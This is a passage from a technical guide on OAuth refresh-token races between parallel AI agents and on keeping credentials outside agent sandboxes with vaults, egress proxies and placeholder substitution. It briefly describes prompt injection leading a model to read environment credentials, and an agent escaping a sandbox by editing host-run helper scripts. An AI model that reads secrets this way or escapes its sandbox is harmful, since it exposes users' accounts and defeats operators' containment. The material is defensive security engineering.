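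### Rotation and reuse detection

A thief who copies a refresh token can use it to get new access tokens for months. Refresh-token rotation is meant to reveal such copies. Each refresh returns a new refresh token and invalidates the old one, and the server records which token replaced which.

If a thief has copied R1, the thief and the agent will both try to use it. Whoever uses it second presents a token that the server has already replaced. The server can't tell which of them is the thief, so it revokes R2, the current refresh token. The thief can then no longer renew access, and the user has to log in again.

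Rotation detects the theft of a refresh token only if both the thief and the legitimate agent use that token. If the user has stopped using the agent, a thief can keep refreshing indefinitely, because the server receives what looks like an ordinary sequence of requests.

Servers differ in how much they revoke. RFC 9700 requires them to revoke the active refresh token. According to WorkOS, the login service Auth0 invalidates every refresh token descended from the same login. WorkOS also says that RFC 9700 calls for revoking access tokens, but the section it cites mentions only the refresh token. If a server revokes only the refresh token, a thief can keep using a stolen access token until it expires.

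For public clients, the IETF lets authorization servers choose between rotating refresh tokens and tying them to a cryptographic key, for example with DPoP. If the tokens are tied to a key, processes that share the key can keep using the same refresh token. The Model Context Protocol requires rotation for every public client, so even a server that ties refresh tokens to keys must rotate them, and its users face the race described below. Neither the IETF nor the protocol requires rotation for confidential clients, which authenticate with their own credential at each refresh, but some providers rotate these clients' tokens too.

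### How two agents log each other out

Now suppose the user has two agents open, A and B, which read the same stored login. Their access token expires at noon:

| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Authorization server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00.0 | Reads R1 | Reads R1 | |
| 12:00:00.1 | Sends R1 | | |
| 12:00:00.2 | | | Invalidates R1 and returns R2 |
| 12:00:00.3 | Saves R2 | Sends R1 | |
| 12:00:00.4 | | | Finds that R1 has already been used |

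The server rejects B's request with the error `invalid_grant`. If the server does nothing else, R2 still works, and B can recover by reading the store again. But a server that checks for reuse also revokes R2. Agent A may keep working for an hour, because its new access token is still valid. At one o'clock A sends R2 and gets `invalid_grant` too, and the user has to log in again. The delay makes the fault hard to diagnose, because B may have closed by then.

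A program can also cause a replay by itself. If a long-running process keeps its settings in memory and later writes them all back to disk, it may overwrite R2 with R1. The next refresh then sends R1, which the server replaced long ago.

### Reports from GitLab, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

GitLab's command-line tool, `glab`, can run as a local MCP server. An agent may keep that server running while it starts separate `glab` commands for individual tool calls, and all these processes share one login with single-use refresh tokens. According to GitLab's *fix(auth): avoid keyring write contention on concurrent OAuth refresh*, users reported having to log in again almost every day. An earlier attempt to fix this covered only the configuration file, but `glab` had started keeping its refresh tokens in the operating system's keyring by default.

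The newer change makes each process read the latest tokens before refreshing and skip the refresh if they are still valid. If a process gets `invalid_grant`, it checks whether another process has saved a newer token and uses that one, retrying only a few times. This works only if the server hasn't revoked the newer token too. Two processes can still read R1 at the same time and both send it. GitLab planned a lock between processes as a follow-up.

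Claude Code received several fixes for token refresh in 2026. According to MintMCP, a fix in February addressed a race between simultaneous instances. In April, version 2.1.118 fixed a bug in which one refresh could overwrite a newer token in the macOS Keychain, and another in which a busy process refreshed without holding its lock. In May, version 2.1.136 fixed a bug that made refresh tokens disappear when several MCP servers refreshed at once and had forced some users to log in daily.

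The race then appeared again. In *Claude Code MCP Unauthorized?*, Mercer, a pen name used by the connector company Aident, summarises a bug report about versions 2.1.222 and 2.1.226. Several processes started within seconds of each other, one refreshed successfully, another got `invalid_grant`, and every session had to log in again. Mercer advises keeping one session open and logging in there once, and warns against switching to a copied API key just to stop the errors. The warning is sensible because switching avoids the race by giving up short-lived credentials.

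OpenAI's Codex already compared its tokens with those in `auth.json` before refreshing, but *Fixed a hole in token refresh logic for app server (#11802)* describes a case this check missed. Two instances share a login, then the user logs in to a different account, which overwrites the file. The first instance refreshes the old account's token but can't save the result because the file now belongs to the other account. The second instance still has the used token in memory and can't find its replacement.

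In Cursor, the problem appeared across windows. In *OAuth MCPs still require daily re-auth on 3.3.30*, a user with about four windows open reported that at least one MCP server needed a new login within a day, and asked for a single token store shared by all the windows.

These reports show that several widely used agents have had trouble with shared logins, but not how many users it affected.

### A refresh routine for one machine

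The following pseudocode prevents the race among processes on one computer if they all use it. `rejected` is the access token that the MCP server just refused, if any.

```text
get_access_token(server, rejected):
    token = store.read(server)
    if fresh(token, rejected):
        return token.access

    if this process is already refreshing token.grant:
        wait for that refresh and return its access token

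    take the lock for token.grant, waiting at most 30 seconds
    try:
        token = store.read(server)
        if fresh(token, rejected):
            return token.access

        reply = send token.refresh to the token endpoint,
                waiting at most 10 seconds
        token.access  = reply.access_token
        token.expires = now + reply.expires_in
        if reply contains refresh_token:
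            token.refresh = reply.refresh_token
        store.replace(server, token)
        return token.access
    finally:
        release the lock

fresh(token, rejected):
    return token.expires > now + 60 seconds
       and token.access is not rejected
```

A token that is valid when the client checks it can expire before the request arrives, and the client's and server's clocks may disagree, so the client should refresh the token some time before it expires. The MCP client in Harn, an open-source programming language, uses a margin of 60 seconds. WorkOS considers that the minimum and suggests five minutes as a default. It also recommends refreshing in the background after about three quarters of the token's lifetime, with some random variation so that refresh requests for tokens issued together don't all reach the token endpoint at the same time. For a one-hour token, its sample code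 picks a moment between 42 and 48 minutes.

A server can revoke an access token before its stated expiry, so a client that relies only on its own clock would keep sending the revoked token until then. When the server rejects a token, the client can compare it with the stored one. If they differ, another process has already replaced the token, and the client can use the new one instead of refreshing again.

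**Joining a running refresh.** Most agents make several tool calls at once within a single process. The first call that finds an expired token starts the refresh, and the others wait for its result. This takes about ten lines of code and no extra infrastructure.

A process can't detect that another is refreshing the token, so they need a shared lock. The process doing the refresh has to hold the lock during both the network request and the save. If it released the lock before saving the new refresh token, another process could still read the old one and send it.

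There must also be one lock per refresh token, not one per server or audience. In *Running into 'invalid_grant' issues with MRRT*, robin.martin found that an Auth0 library used a separate lock for each audience, although several audiences shared one refresh token. Parallel requests for two audiences therefore took different locks and could send the same token.

After B gets the lock, it needs to read the store again, because A has usually just saved R2. Without this second read, B would still send R1, only later, and the lock would be almost useless.

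The client saves R2 before it makes any tool call, because R1 no longer works. It writes the new version of the token file to a temporary file in the same folder, with owner-only permissions, and then renames the temporary file over the old one. A process that reads the token file during the save gets either the complete old version or the complete new one.

**Logging out.** Logout should take the same lock, as it does in Harn. Otherwise a refresh already under way could save new tokens just after the user deletes the old ones.

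### Why the lock needs its own file

It may seem convenient to lock the temporary file, since the client creates one anyway. On macOS and Linux, however, a lock belongs to the underlying file, not to its name, and renaming the file takes the lock with it:

1. A creates `credentials.tmp`, locks it and starts to refresh.
2. B opens `credentials.tmp` and waits for the lock.
3. A writes R2 to the file, renames it to `credentials.json` and releases the lock.
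4. B gets its lock, but the file it has opened is now `credentials.json`.
5. C finds no `credentials.tmp`, creates a new one and locks it.

B and C now both hold a lock and can refresh at the same time. B may also write directly into the live credentials file, which it still treats as a temporary copy. Giving each process its own temporary file doesn't help either, because the processes then never compete for the same lock.

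Locking `credentials.json` itself fails for a similar reason. After A replaces the file, B holds a lock on the old version, which no longer has a name, while C can lock the new one. If B reads from the file it already has open, it also gets R1 again. The processes need to lock a separate file, such as `credentials.lock`, that nothing renames or deletes.

### Lost responses

The routine can't recover R2 if the network connection drops or the agent crashes after the server replaces R1 but before the agent saves R2. The store then contains R1, which no longer works, and no process has R2. Bindify's *MCP OAuth is broken* gives the example of Linear, a project management service whose refresh tokens work only once, so the user has to log in again if a response is lost.

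The client can make this less likely by checking that it can write to the store before it sends R1. A full disk or a locked keychain then causes an error while R1 is still valid. The client should also finish any refresh in progress before it shuts down.

After a timeout, the client should send the refresh token R1 once more while it still holds the lock. If the first request never reached the server, the second one works normally. If only the response was lost, the server may treat the second request as theft and revoke the replacement token, R2, but the user loses little because nobody received R2.

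### Locks left behind

The operating system releases its built-in locks when the process holding them ends, so a crash doesn't leave a lock behind. Some programs instead create a file and treat its existence as the lock. If such a program crashes, the file remains and blocks every later refresh. The next process could delete any lock file older than a minute, but the original process might still be running slowly and acting as if it holds the lock.

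On Linux, a command that an agent starts during a token refresh may inherit the open lock file and keep the system lock for as long as it runs. If that command is a development web server, no process can refresh the token until the user stops the server. The harness should therefore mark the lock file so that child processes don't inherit it.

A process that can't get the lock in time should read the store once more and, if the token is still old, report a temporary error. It must not refresh without the lock, which Claude Code did until one of its April bug fixes. Long waits should be rare. A May 2026 log in *Cursor does not refresh OAuth access tokens for MCP Servers* shows a Cursor process holding its lock for 165 milliseconds.

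### Keychains

A system credential store doesn't coordinate the programs that use it. According to GitLab, each write to the keyring replaces the one before it. A client therefore needs the lock file even if it keeps no tokens in files.

A refreshed token can also be lost when several MCP servers' tokens share one entry in the store. If one process refreshes the tracker's token while another refreshes the calendar's, they take different locks because they use different refresh tokens. Each process reads the whole entry, changes its own part and writes everything back. If both read the entry before either writes, the second write replaces the other server's new token with the old one. Keeping each server's tokens in a separate entry avoids this. Otherwise, the client needs a second, short lock around every change to the shared entry.

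A client should also distinguish an empty credential store from one it couldn't read. SynapseAI's *Concurrent sub-agents trigger “Not logged in” errors when ~/.claude/.credentials.json is absent*, a copy of a Claude Code bug report, describes parallel agents on macOS that reported having no login although their token was valid. The errors cleared within two minutes without a new login, so opening a login page would have interrupted the user unnecessarily.

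### Containers and several machines

File locks work best on a local disk. Some network file systems apply locks only on the computer that requested them, so agents on two computers can both hold the lock at once. These file systems may also return an old version of a file for a few seconds, so the second read could return R1.

Copying a login to another machine creates the same race without a lock. The copies work until one of them refreshes, which leaves the others with a used token. *why my claude switcher broke overnight* (nihal111, 2026) describes switching between saved copies of two Claude logins. This worked for a day, but the next morning both copies failed with `invalid_grant` because other processes had refreshed the logins.

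Automated builds often start by copying credentials from a secret store onto an empty machine. The first build refreshes the login, which replaces R1 with R2, and then deletes its machine along with R2. The second build therefore starts with R1 from the store. For Codex, OpenAI recommends a machine that keeps `auth.json` on disk between jobs, where Codex can update it in place.

A container on the same computer can share the live store instead of a copy, but it needs the whole folder, including the lock file. If the user shares only the credentials file, Linux normally blocks renaming another file over it, so the atomic save fails. Sharing the folder also lets code in the container read the refresh token.

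Logging in separately on each machine is usually simpler. Each login then has its own sequence of refresh tokens, so the machines can't interfere with each other. But some providers limit this. Bindify says GitHub allows ten tokens per user for each OAuth application and silently revokes the oldest when the user creates another.

### Conditional writes, reuse intervals and a single refresher

Hosted agents run on many machines and usually keep tokens in a database. SAM, in *The Rotating Token Race*, described the problem on a platform for coding agents, where two Codex sessions on the same project shared a refresh token. A file lock doesn't reach across machines, so developers have to coordinate in another way:

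| Method | Where it works | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| File lock | One machine with a local disk | Duplicate refreshes | Every program must use it |
| Conditional database write | Machines that share a database | An old token overwriting a newer one | Duplicate requests still reach the authorization server |
| Reuse interval | Anywhere, if the server offers it | Logouts caused by near-simultaneous refreshes | A thief can use it too |
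| Single refresh service | Anywhere that can reach the service | Several processes holding the refresh token | An outage or break-in affects every agent |

Developers often use a lock in Redis, a shared data store. WorkOS points out that such a lock is really a lease, which expires after a set time. If a worker takes a ten-second lease and then pauses for twelve seconds, another worker can start a second refresh, and the first will still continue its own when it resumes. The lease reduces duplicate requests but doesn't prevent all of them.

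WorkOS recommends adding a version number to the database row and saving new tokens only if that number hasn't changed. For a worker that read version 7, the save looks like this:

```sql
UPDATE oauth_tokens
SET access_token = :access, refresh_token = :refresh,
    expires_at = :expiry, version = version + 1
WHERE id = :id AND version = 7;
```

If another worker has already saved version 8, the slow worker's update changes no rows, so the slow worker discards its result and reads the current tokens. This prevents it from overwriting version 8, but both workers have already contacted the authorization server, which may have revoked the login. The version number also records the order in which workers saved their tokens, which may differ from the order in which the server issued them. If a server gives each worker a different refresh token and accepts only the latest, the database may keep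 one that the server no longer accepts.

The authorization server can handle the race with a reuse interval, a short time after a refresh during which it accepts the old token again and doesn't treat it as stolen. Okta's interval is 30 seconds by default and can be set from 0 to 60, according to WorkOS, and a second request with R1 returns the same R2. In the timeline above, both agents would end up with R2. A client that lost the server's response can also recover if it retries within the interval, which the ten-second timeout in the pseudocode allows.

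This makes theft harder to detect. If a thief sends a stolen R1 ten seconds after the agent does, the server gives the thief R2 without flagging the reuse. It may still detect the theft later, if the agent and the thief use R2 more than 30 seconds apart. But a thief who always refreshes just after the agent can avoid detection, and the expiry time of a stolen access token helps the thief predict when the agent will refresh. If the agent refreshes at random times, its refreshes are harder to predict.

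A server can reduce the risk by accepting R1 again only until someone uses R2. Setting the interval to zero gives the strictest detection, but ordinary races then set off the same alarm as thefts, so the alarm is of little use to an operator whose users run parallel agents. For desktop agents, a short interval seems better than zero. An attacker who can read the token store will usually find the newest token there anyway, and users who have to log in every day may approve a malicious login page out of habit.

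The remaining option is to let only one service hold the refresh token and have every agent ask it for access tokens, as hosted vaults do. On a single computer, the service could be a background process. The agents can't replay a refresh token because they never receive it. If the service runs as several copies for reliability, those copies still have to coordinate.

### When a refresh fails

A failed refresh can mean that the login has ended or only that the server is briefly unavailable, and clients have mistaken each for the other. *Improved token refresh handling to address "Re-connecting" behavior (#6231)* explains that Codex treated expired, used and revoked refresh tokens as temporary errors and kept retrying them. Claude Code made the opposite mistake, asking users to log in again after a single failed refresh, until a fix that MintMCP dates to July.

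| Result | Likely meaning | What the client should do |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, HTTP 429 or a server error | Temporary problem | Keep the tokens and retry after increasing, partly random delays |
| `invalid_grant`, and the store has a newer refresh token | Another process refreshed first | Use the newer tokens |
| `invalid_grant`, and the store is unchanged | The login has ended | Stop and ask the user to log in |
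| `invalid_client` | The server doesn't accept the client's identity | Repair the registration, then log in again |

The second row applies only if the client reads the store again before it reports an error. If the newer refresh token also fails, the server has probably revoked the whole login, and more attempts won't help.

Some providers don't fit this table. WorkOS notes that Microsoft returns `invalid_grant` for expired tokens, disabled accounts and changed passwords, and gives the actual reason in a separate code. Slack can report an error in a response with the HTTP status 200, which normally means success. Until March, this prevented Claude Code from detecting that a Slack refresh token had expired, so it never prompted the user to log in. A client that supports many providers therefore needs an up-to-date list of their error codes.

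When a new login is necessary, the client should keep the old tokens until the login succeeds. Claude Code used to revoke them first, so a user who chose to log in again and then closed the browser page lost a working connection. If an unattended job needs a new login, the harness should save the job's progress and notify someone, because retrying cannot replace the missing consent.

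## Supplying credentials outside the model's reach

Telling a model to protect a token, or removing the token from the text it reads, doesn't help much if code the model runs can open the file that holds the token. The alternative is to keep the token on a system the code can't reach and add it to each request on the way out. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) explains that where the credential is physically located during an authenticated call determines what an attacker who controls the agent's instructions can reach.

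Agent platforms use two designs. In one, the model names an MCP tool, and a proxy outside the sandbox fetches the token from a vault and calls the MCP server. In the other, code in the sandbox sends an ordinary web request containing a placeholder that can't be used as a credential, and a network proxy replaces it with the real one. The second design is for scripts and command-line programs, which usually read a key from an environment variable.

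### How Anthropic moved tokens out of the container

Managed Agents is Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the company's engineers first put the harness, sandbox and session log in a single container. This design was simple to build and let the harness edit files directly. But code written by the model ran next to the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get the model to read its environment. An attacker with those credentials could start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them.

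Tokens with narrower permissions would have reduced the damage. But Anthropic's engineers were reluctant to rely on them, because choosing safe permissions means guessing what a model can't do with a limited token, and that guess becomes less reliable as models improve. Instead, they separated the system's parts. The harness now runs outside the container and calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting text back. The session log is stored separately, and OAuth tokens for MCP servers are kept in a vault.

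If an agent built on this service uses the imaginary issue tracker, a tool call works like this:

1. The model proposes a call to `list_issues`.
2. The call goes to an MCP proxy on Anthropic's side, with a token that identifies the session.
3. The proxy uses the session token to find the vaults that the developer attached to the session. It looks for a credential stored under the tracker's server address.
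4. The proxy adds the tracker's access token to the request and sends it to the tracker's MCP server.
5. The issues return through the proxy to the harness, which adds them to the model's input.

This harness never receives the access token, unlike the harness of an ordinary desktop agent. If it logs its requests, it can leak only the session token, which the tracker doesn't accept.

The application that uses the service has to obtain the user's tokens first, through a login of its own. It then stores them in the vault in a form like this:

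```json
{
  "type": "mcp_oauth",
  "mcp_server_url": "https://mcp.tracker.example/mcp",
  "access_token": "A1",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-05T13:00:00Z",
  "refresh": {
    "token_endpoint": "https://login.tracker.example/token",
    "client_id": "https://agent.example/oauth/client.json",
    "refresh_token": "R1",
    "token_endpoint_auth": { "type": "none" }
  }
}
```

Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* states that nobody can change a credential's server address or token endpoint after it is created, and that the API never returns the secret fields. Someone who gains access to the vault's settings therefore can't point an existing token at their own server. If no credential matches the server's address, the proxy tries to connect without one. If several vaults contain a match, it uses the first match.

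OpenAI offers a similar vault for its Agents API. It also matches credentials by server address, but when several match, the developer can name the one to use.

Both companies refresh the access token if the developer supplies the refresh details. If the application then stops using its own copy of the refresh token, only the vault refreshes the access token, which prevents parallel agents from logging each other out.

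The vault doesn't control which people in a company can use its tokens. An earlier version of Anthropic's vault page warned that anyone with an API key for a workspace can attach that workspace's vaults to a session. That person can't read Alice's tracker token, but they can run an agent that uses it.

In April 2026 the security company Pluto Security examined the service from inside a sandbox and published the results as *Inside Claude Managed Agents* (2026). The company called the vault the platform's strongest security property, but that judgement draws on Anthropic's account of the design, and most of the company's tests probed the sandbox and its network. The tests confirmed that the agent could read environment variables, attached files and the system prompt, so the vault does not protect a token that a developer puts in any of those places.

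### Can code in the sandbox read the Git token?

Git doesn't fit the first design well, because a coding agent runs `git pull` and `git push` inside the sandbox. The developer gives Managed Agents a GitHub token for each private repository, and Anthropic's descriptions of how the token is handled differ in an important detail.

*Scaling Managed Agents* says the service uses the token to clone the repository while it prepares the sandbox, and then to "wire it into the local git remote". On an ordinary computer, this would mean an address such as:

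```text
https://x-access-token:TOKEN@github.com/org/repo.git
```

Git saves that address in the repository's `.git/config` file, where any program in the sandbox could read it. According to the article, pushing and pulling work without the agent ever handling the token. This could mean the token is outside the sandbox, or only that the agent doesn't need to open the file.

Other documents describe a proxy. *Managed Agents*, a set of developer notes that appears to be a copy of Anthropic's own programming guide, states that the token never enters the container and that code running there can't read it. Git traffic and GitHub API calls for the attached repository go through a proxy on Anthropic's side, which adds the token after the request has left the sandbox. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* describes a similar setup for a related product, in which GitHub credentials stay encrypted on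 Anthropic's servers and a GitHub proxy attaches them.

Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub*, the official page for this feature, says that the API doesn't return the token and that developers can replace it during a session, but it doesn't say whether code in the sandbox can read the token.

The proxy is the more likely reading, since two documents describe it plainly and the third is compatible with it. A developer who needs to be sure can attach a test repository with a token that has few permissions and run these commands in the sandbox:

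```sh
git remote -v
git config --list --show-origin
```

If the token is in Git's settings, one of them will print it. A clean result rules out only Git's settings, so the token could still be elsewhere in the file system.

The repository token is separate from the credential for GitHub's MCP server. According to the developer notes, an agent pushes a branch with the repository token, then opens the pull request through the MCP server with a credential from the vault. After a suspected leak, the developer has to revoke both.

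### From the sandbox to the service, with a placeholder

Many services have no MCP server, or have one that lacks what a script needs. At first, Anthropic's vaults didn't work with command-line programs such as `aws` or `stripe`. The *Managed Agents* notes recommended defining a custom tool instead, which the developer's own application runs with a key it already has. Anthropic's vaults now also support placeholders, as do OpenAI's. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) explains how Google's Gemini Managed Agents use the same idea.

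The network proxy first has to receive the request. Most programs send their web traffic to a proxy if the `HTTPS_PROXY` environment variable contains its address, but programs written in different languages read different variables. Pluto Security found ten variables containing the proxy's address in Anthropic's sandbox. A program can also ignore all of them, so the network has to block every other route. When the researchers removed the variables and tried to connect directly, they failed because the container couldn't look up host names and a firewall dropped the connections.

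A program that wants to reach GitHub through the proxy begins by asking for a connection:

```http
CONNECT api.github.com:443 HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com:443
```

The proxy checks the host against its rules. OpenAI uses two lists: `allowed_domains` specifies which hosts the sandbox can connect to, and the credential's `allowed_hosts` specifies which of those may receive the secret. A coding task may need to download packages from a dozen hosts, only one of which should receive the GitHub token.

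With HTTPS, the client encrypts its headers for the server, so a proxy that merely forwarded the traffic couldn't find the placeholder. The proxy therefore ends the encrypted connection itself, a step called TLS termination. It presents a certificate for `api.github.com` that it has signed with its own certificate authority. The sandbox accepts this certificate because its operator has configured it to trust that authority. The open-source program *agentkernel 0.18.1* works this way, with a generated authority and a separate certificate for each host. In Anthropic's sandbox, Pluto Security saw certificates from an authority named "sandbox-egress-production TLS Inspection CA".

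The proxy can now read the whole request. It replaces the placeholder with the secret and opens a second encrypted connection, to the real GitHub. It has to check GitHub's certificate carefully, because the program in the sandbox receives only the proxy's certificate and can't check GitHub's itself. GitHub's response then travels back along the same two connections.

TLS termination lets the proxy's operator read everything the sandbox sends, including any other secrets. The certificate authority's private key must also stay with the proxy, because anyone who copied it could impersonate any website to programs that trust the authority.

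### OpenAI's GitHub example

OpenAI demonstrates the design with a GitHub token. The developer stores the token in a vault under the name `GITHUB_TOKEN`, lists `api.github.com` as its only host and attaches the vault to a session. The agent then runs this command in the sandbox:

```sh
curl https://api.github.com/user \
  -H "Authorization: Bearer $GITHUB_TOKEN"
```

The shell fills in the variable before `curl` starts. If the placeholder is `placeholder-7f31` (an invented value), `curl` sends this request:

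```http
GET /user HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer placeholder-7f31
```

After the proxy has replaced the placeholder, GitHub receives:

```http
GET /user HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer ghp_ExampleOfARealToken
```

GitHub accepts the token and returns the user's account details as JSON. If the model prints the variable, for example with `echo "$GITHUB_TOKEN"`, the output is `placeholder-7f31`. The model could put that value in its reply or commit it to a public repository without giving away the token, because GitHub doesn't recognise the placeholder.

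If `api.github.com` is missing from `allowed_domains`, the sandbox can't connect to it. If it is missing only from the credential's `allowed_hosts`, the sandbox can connect, but the proxy doesn't supply the token.

Products differ in how they handle that second case. Anthropic forwards the request with the placeholder still in it. The service then rejects it much as it would reject an expired token, so the developer may look for the fault in the wrong place. NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes, blocks the request. According to NVIDIA's *Providers*, the proxy returns the HTTP error 403 with the reason `credential_endpoint_mismatch` and records a security finding that contains neither the secret nor the placeholder. This makes the fault easier to diagnose and alerts the operator when code tries to send a credential to the wrong destination.

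### Overwriting the header, or calling a local address

Some proxies can supply a credential without a placeholder to replace. Docker Sandboxes run coding agents in isolation on the user's own computer, and the proxy runs on the same machine, outside the sandbox. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, for services the proxy recognizes, such as GitHub or OpenAI, it overwrites the authentication header with the real credential, regardless of what the sandbox sent. The sandbox variable that would normally hold the key can contain any text, such as `proxy-managed`, and is needed only because some programs won't start without a key.

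For other services, Docker has an experimental feature called custom secrets, which uses placeholders. For MCP servers, Docker uses the first design, in which its MCP gateway keeps the servers' secrets on the host and connects to the servers for the agent.

Another variation avoids TLS termination. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security architecture for healthcare AI agents in which a second container next to each agent holds that agent's keys. When the agent needs Anthropic's API, it sends the request to `localhost:8443/v1/messages`. The second container adds the key and forwards the request to `api.anthropic.com`. Because the agent connects to the second container at its own address, nothing has to imitate Anthropic's certificate. This works only with programs that let the user change the server's address, which many command-line tools don't.

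### Four products compared

| | OpenAI vaults | Anthropic vaults | Docker Sandboxes | NVIDIA OpenShell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where a secret may go | One MCP server address, or exact host names | One MCP server address, or listed hosts; the developer can lift the host limit | The service's domains, or hosts the user lists, with wildcards | Host, port and path |
| Can someone read it back? | Not through the API | Not through the API | The secret list shows a partly masked value; the secret itself is on the user's computer | Commands show names, never values |
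| Who refreshes tokens | OpenAI, for MCP logins | Anthropic, for MCP logins | The proxy handles OAuth exchanges; it can also fetch tokens from a program on the host | The gateway, for several login types |
| When a changed secret reaches running sessions | Sandbox secrets: only in a new session | At the next periodic check, without a restart | Without a restart for service secrets | After the sandbox's next check; running programs keep their old environment |
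| Not covered | Plain HTTP, ports other than 443 and 8443, self-hosted sandboxes | Keys in a web address, self-hosted sandboxes | Plain HTTP, request bodies | Cookies, binary WebSocket messages, connections the proxy can't read as HTTP |

NVIDIA's binding is the narrowest. A path rule can matter when one host serves several customers or unrelated interfaces, because a rule for the host alone lets the secret go to all of them. At the other extreme, Anthropic's unrestricted setting is meant for programs whose destinations the developer can't list in advance. Anthropic strongly recommends listing the allowed hosts, because otherwise the proxy will send the secret to any host the sandbox can reach.

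"Write-only" means less for Docker because the vault is the user's own credential store. On Linux without a keyring, Docker saves secrets in a file protected only by permissions. The sandboxed agent can't reach this file unless the user has shared its folder with the sandbox.

Docker can also run a command on the host, such as `gh auth token`, whenever it needs a secret, so that it doesn't store a copy. But if the command uses a helper script in a project folder that the agent can edit, the agent can escape the sandbox by changing what the host runs. Docker therefore starts these commands in an empty temporary folder and tells users to keep helper scripts outside any folder that the sandbox can write to.

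How quickly a new credential takes effect matters most after a leak. By default, Docker caches a secret fetched by a command for 55 minutes. If a user revokes and replaces a GitHub token, the agent may keep sending the revoked one for most of an hour, unless the user has told Docker to fetch the secret for every use. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime handles model authentication at the gateway* (2026), a promotional page, puts the delay for OpenShell at about five seconds, but that figure is for the keys used to call AI models. For other credentials, NVIDIA's *Providers v2* says only that running sandboxes check for updates and that programs keep the environment they started with. A development server that is already running may therefore need a restart to use a new credential.

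Deleting a credential from OpenAI's vault does not revoke the token at GitHub or stop a session that is using it, so the developer has to do both separately. Anthropic applies deletions to running sessions at the next check.

### Requests that need the real key

Placeholder replacement works when a program sends the secret exactly as it received it. Some programs instead use the secret in a calculation and send only the result. Amazon's cloud services, for example, expect a signature on each request:

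```text
signature = HMAC-SHA256(key derived from the secret, summary of the request)
```

HMAC is a standard way to sign a message with a short code that only someone with the key can compute. A program in the sandbox derives its key from the placeholder, so the signature is wrong. The proxy can't fix the signature by replacing the placeholder with the secret, because the request contains neither.

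OpenShell solves this for Amazon by having its proxy re-sign the request. NVIDIA says this works with `curl` and with `boto3`, Amazon's Python library. The proxy needs new code for each additional signature scheme. OpenAI tells developers to keep signing keys in their own application and give the agent a tool that performs the signed operation, which also lets the application limit what the agent can request.

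Developers often connect to Git servers over SSH, which can keep private keys in a separate program called an SSH agent. The SSH agent signs data for other programs on request. Docker can connect the sandbox to the SSH agent on the host, so Git in the sandbox can log in and sign commits without being able to copy the key.

Databases have a similar problem. In PostgreSQL's SCRAM login, the client proves that it knows the password without sending it, so a proxy can't insert the real password in transit. *sproxy (secure proxy)* handles this by providing a local database address. The agent's database program logs in there with a token that is valid for one session, and sproxy opens the real connection with the real password. Like OpenShell's signing, this approach requires separate support for each protocol.

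Some logins, such as OAuth's client credentials grant, exchange one secret for another. The proxy can add the client secret to the outgoing request, but the access token comes back in the response. Anthropic replaces text only in outgoing requests, so the token reaches the sandbox in plain form. Anthropic advises developers to carry out the exchange themselves and put the resulting token in the vault. Docker's proxy can handle OAuth exchanges so that the sandbox receives only a placeholder, though an agent's configuration can turn this off.

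### Keys outside the header

Most services take a key from a header, but some expect it elsewhere. With a chat bot, for example, the address of each request may contain the key:

```text
POST /bot<placeholder>/sendMessage
```

NVIDIA's proxy replaces placeholders in headers, paths and query parameters. Anthropic supports placeholders in headers and request bodies. OpenAI tells developers to use a header, and Docker's custom secrets work only in headers that the user has chosen.

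A simple search of the request headers won't find a placeholder used in HTTP Basic authentication, because the client joins the user name and password and encodes them in Base64. OpenShell's proxy decodes the value, replaces the placeholder with the real credential, and encodes the result again.

Replacement in the body is riskier because the body often contains material the agent has been working on. Suppose an agent posts a bug report to GitHub that includes a list of its environment variables. If the proxy replaces placeholders in bodies, it will insert the real token into the report just before GitHub publishes it. If it replaces them only in headers, the report will contain only the placeholder. Anthropic recommends headers alone for most services, but its default is to replace placeholders in both headers and bodies. OpenShell replaces them in bodies only for addresses where the operator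 has enabled it.

WebSocket connections, which stay open so that both sides can send messages at any time, are harder still. A bot may send its token in the first message after the connection opens, when the headers have already passed. OpenShell can replace placeholders in text messages if the operator turns this on, but not in binary ones.

### Programs that reject the placeholder or the certificate

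Some programs check a key's format before using it. A tool that expects a token beginning with `ghp_` may not start if the placeholder lacks that prefix. Docker's custom secrets let the user choose a placeholder that matches the expected format. Other programs check less strictly. In Schmid's example, GitHub's command-line program accepts `GH_TOKEN="dummy"`.

Certificates cause failures that are harder to work around. Many programs use the system's list of trusted authorities, but some carry their own, as Java programs and Python libraries often do. These reject the proxy's certificate until someone adds the local authority to that list too. Other programs pin certificates, meaning they accept only a certificate or key that their developer chose in advance. They reject the proxy's certificate even if everything else in the sandbox trusts it.

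The operator can let such a program connect without TLS termination. The connection works, but the proxy can't read it, so the service receives the placeholder and refuses the login. Putting the real token in the sandbox would let the login succeed, but would give up the protection for that token. A custom tool or an MCP server avoids this, if the developer is willing to build one.

### Sandboxes on the customer's own machines

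Companies sometimes run the sandbox themselves so that their files never leave their network, but the placeholder service may not be available there. OpenAI's sandbox secrets work only in sandboxes that it hosts. Anthropic says customers can get the same behaviour in a self-hosted sandbox by running their own replacement proxy, but they then have to manage the host rules, the certificate authority and the storage for secrets.

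Some hosting companies supply credentials outside the model's reach. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists Vercel, whose firewall adds credentials at the edge of the network, and Cloudflare, which offers a similar feature. It also lists Daytona and Modal, but doesn't mention credential injection for either.

A replacement proxy is of little use if the sandbox can bypass it. Anthropic's *Security model* makes the customer responsible for restricting outgoing traffic and for protecting the environment service key, which the customer's software uses to collect work from Anthropic and return results. Hosted customers don't have this key. Anthropic can't tell when someone has stolen it, and advises customers to keep it in a secrets manager instead of the sandbox image. Customers who run untrusted code in the sandbox should also consider a separate workspace and environment for each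 group of users, so that a stolen key exposes only one group's sessions.

### What the extra step costs

Every proxy adds some delay because requests make an extra stop on the way to the service. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) provides the best available estimate of that delay, from experiments that used a proxy between agents and their MCP tools to simulate failures. To check that the proxy itself didn't distort the results, the study ran six combinations of agent software and model with and without it, and turned the simulated failures off.

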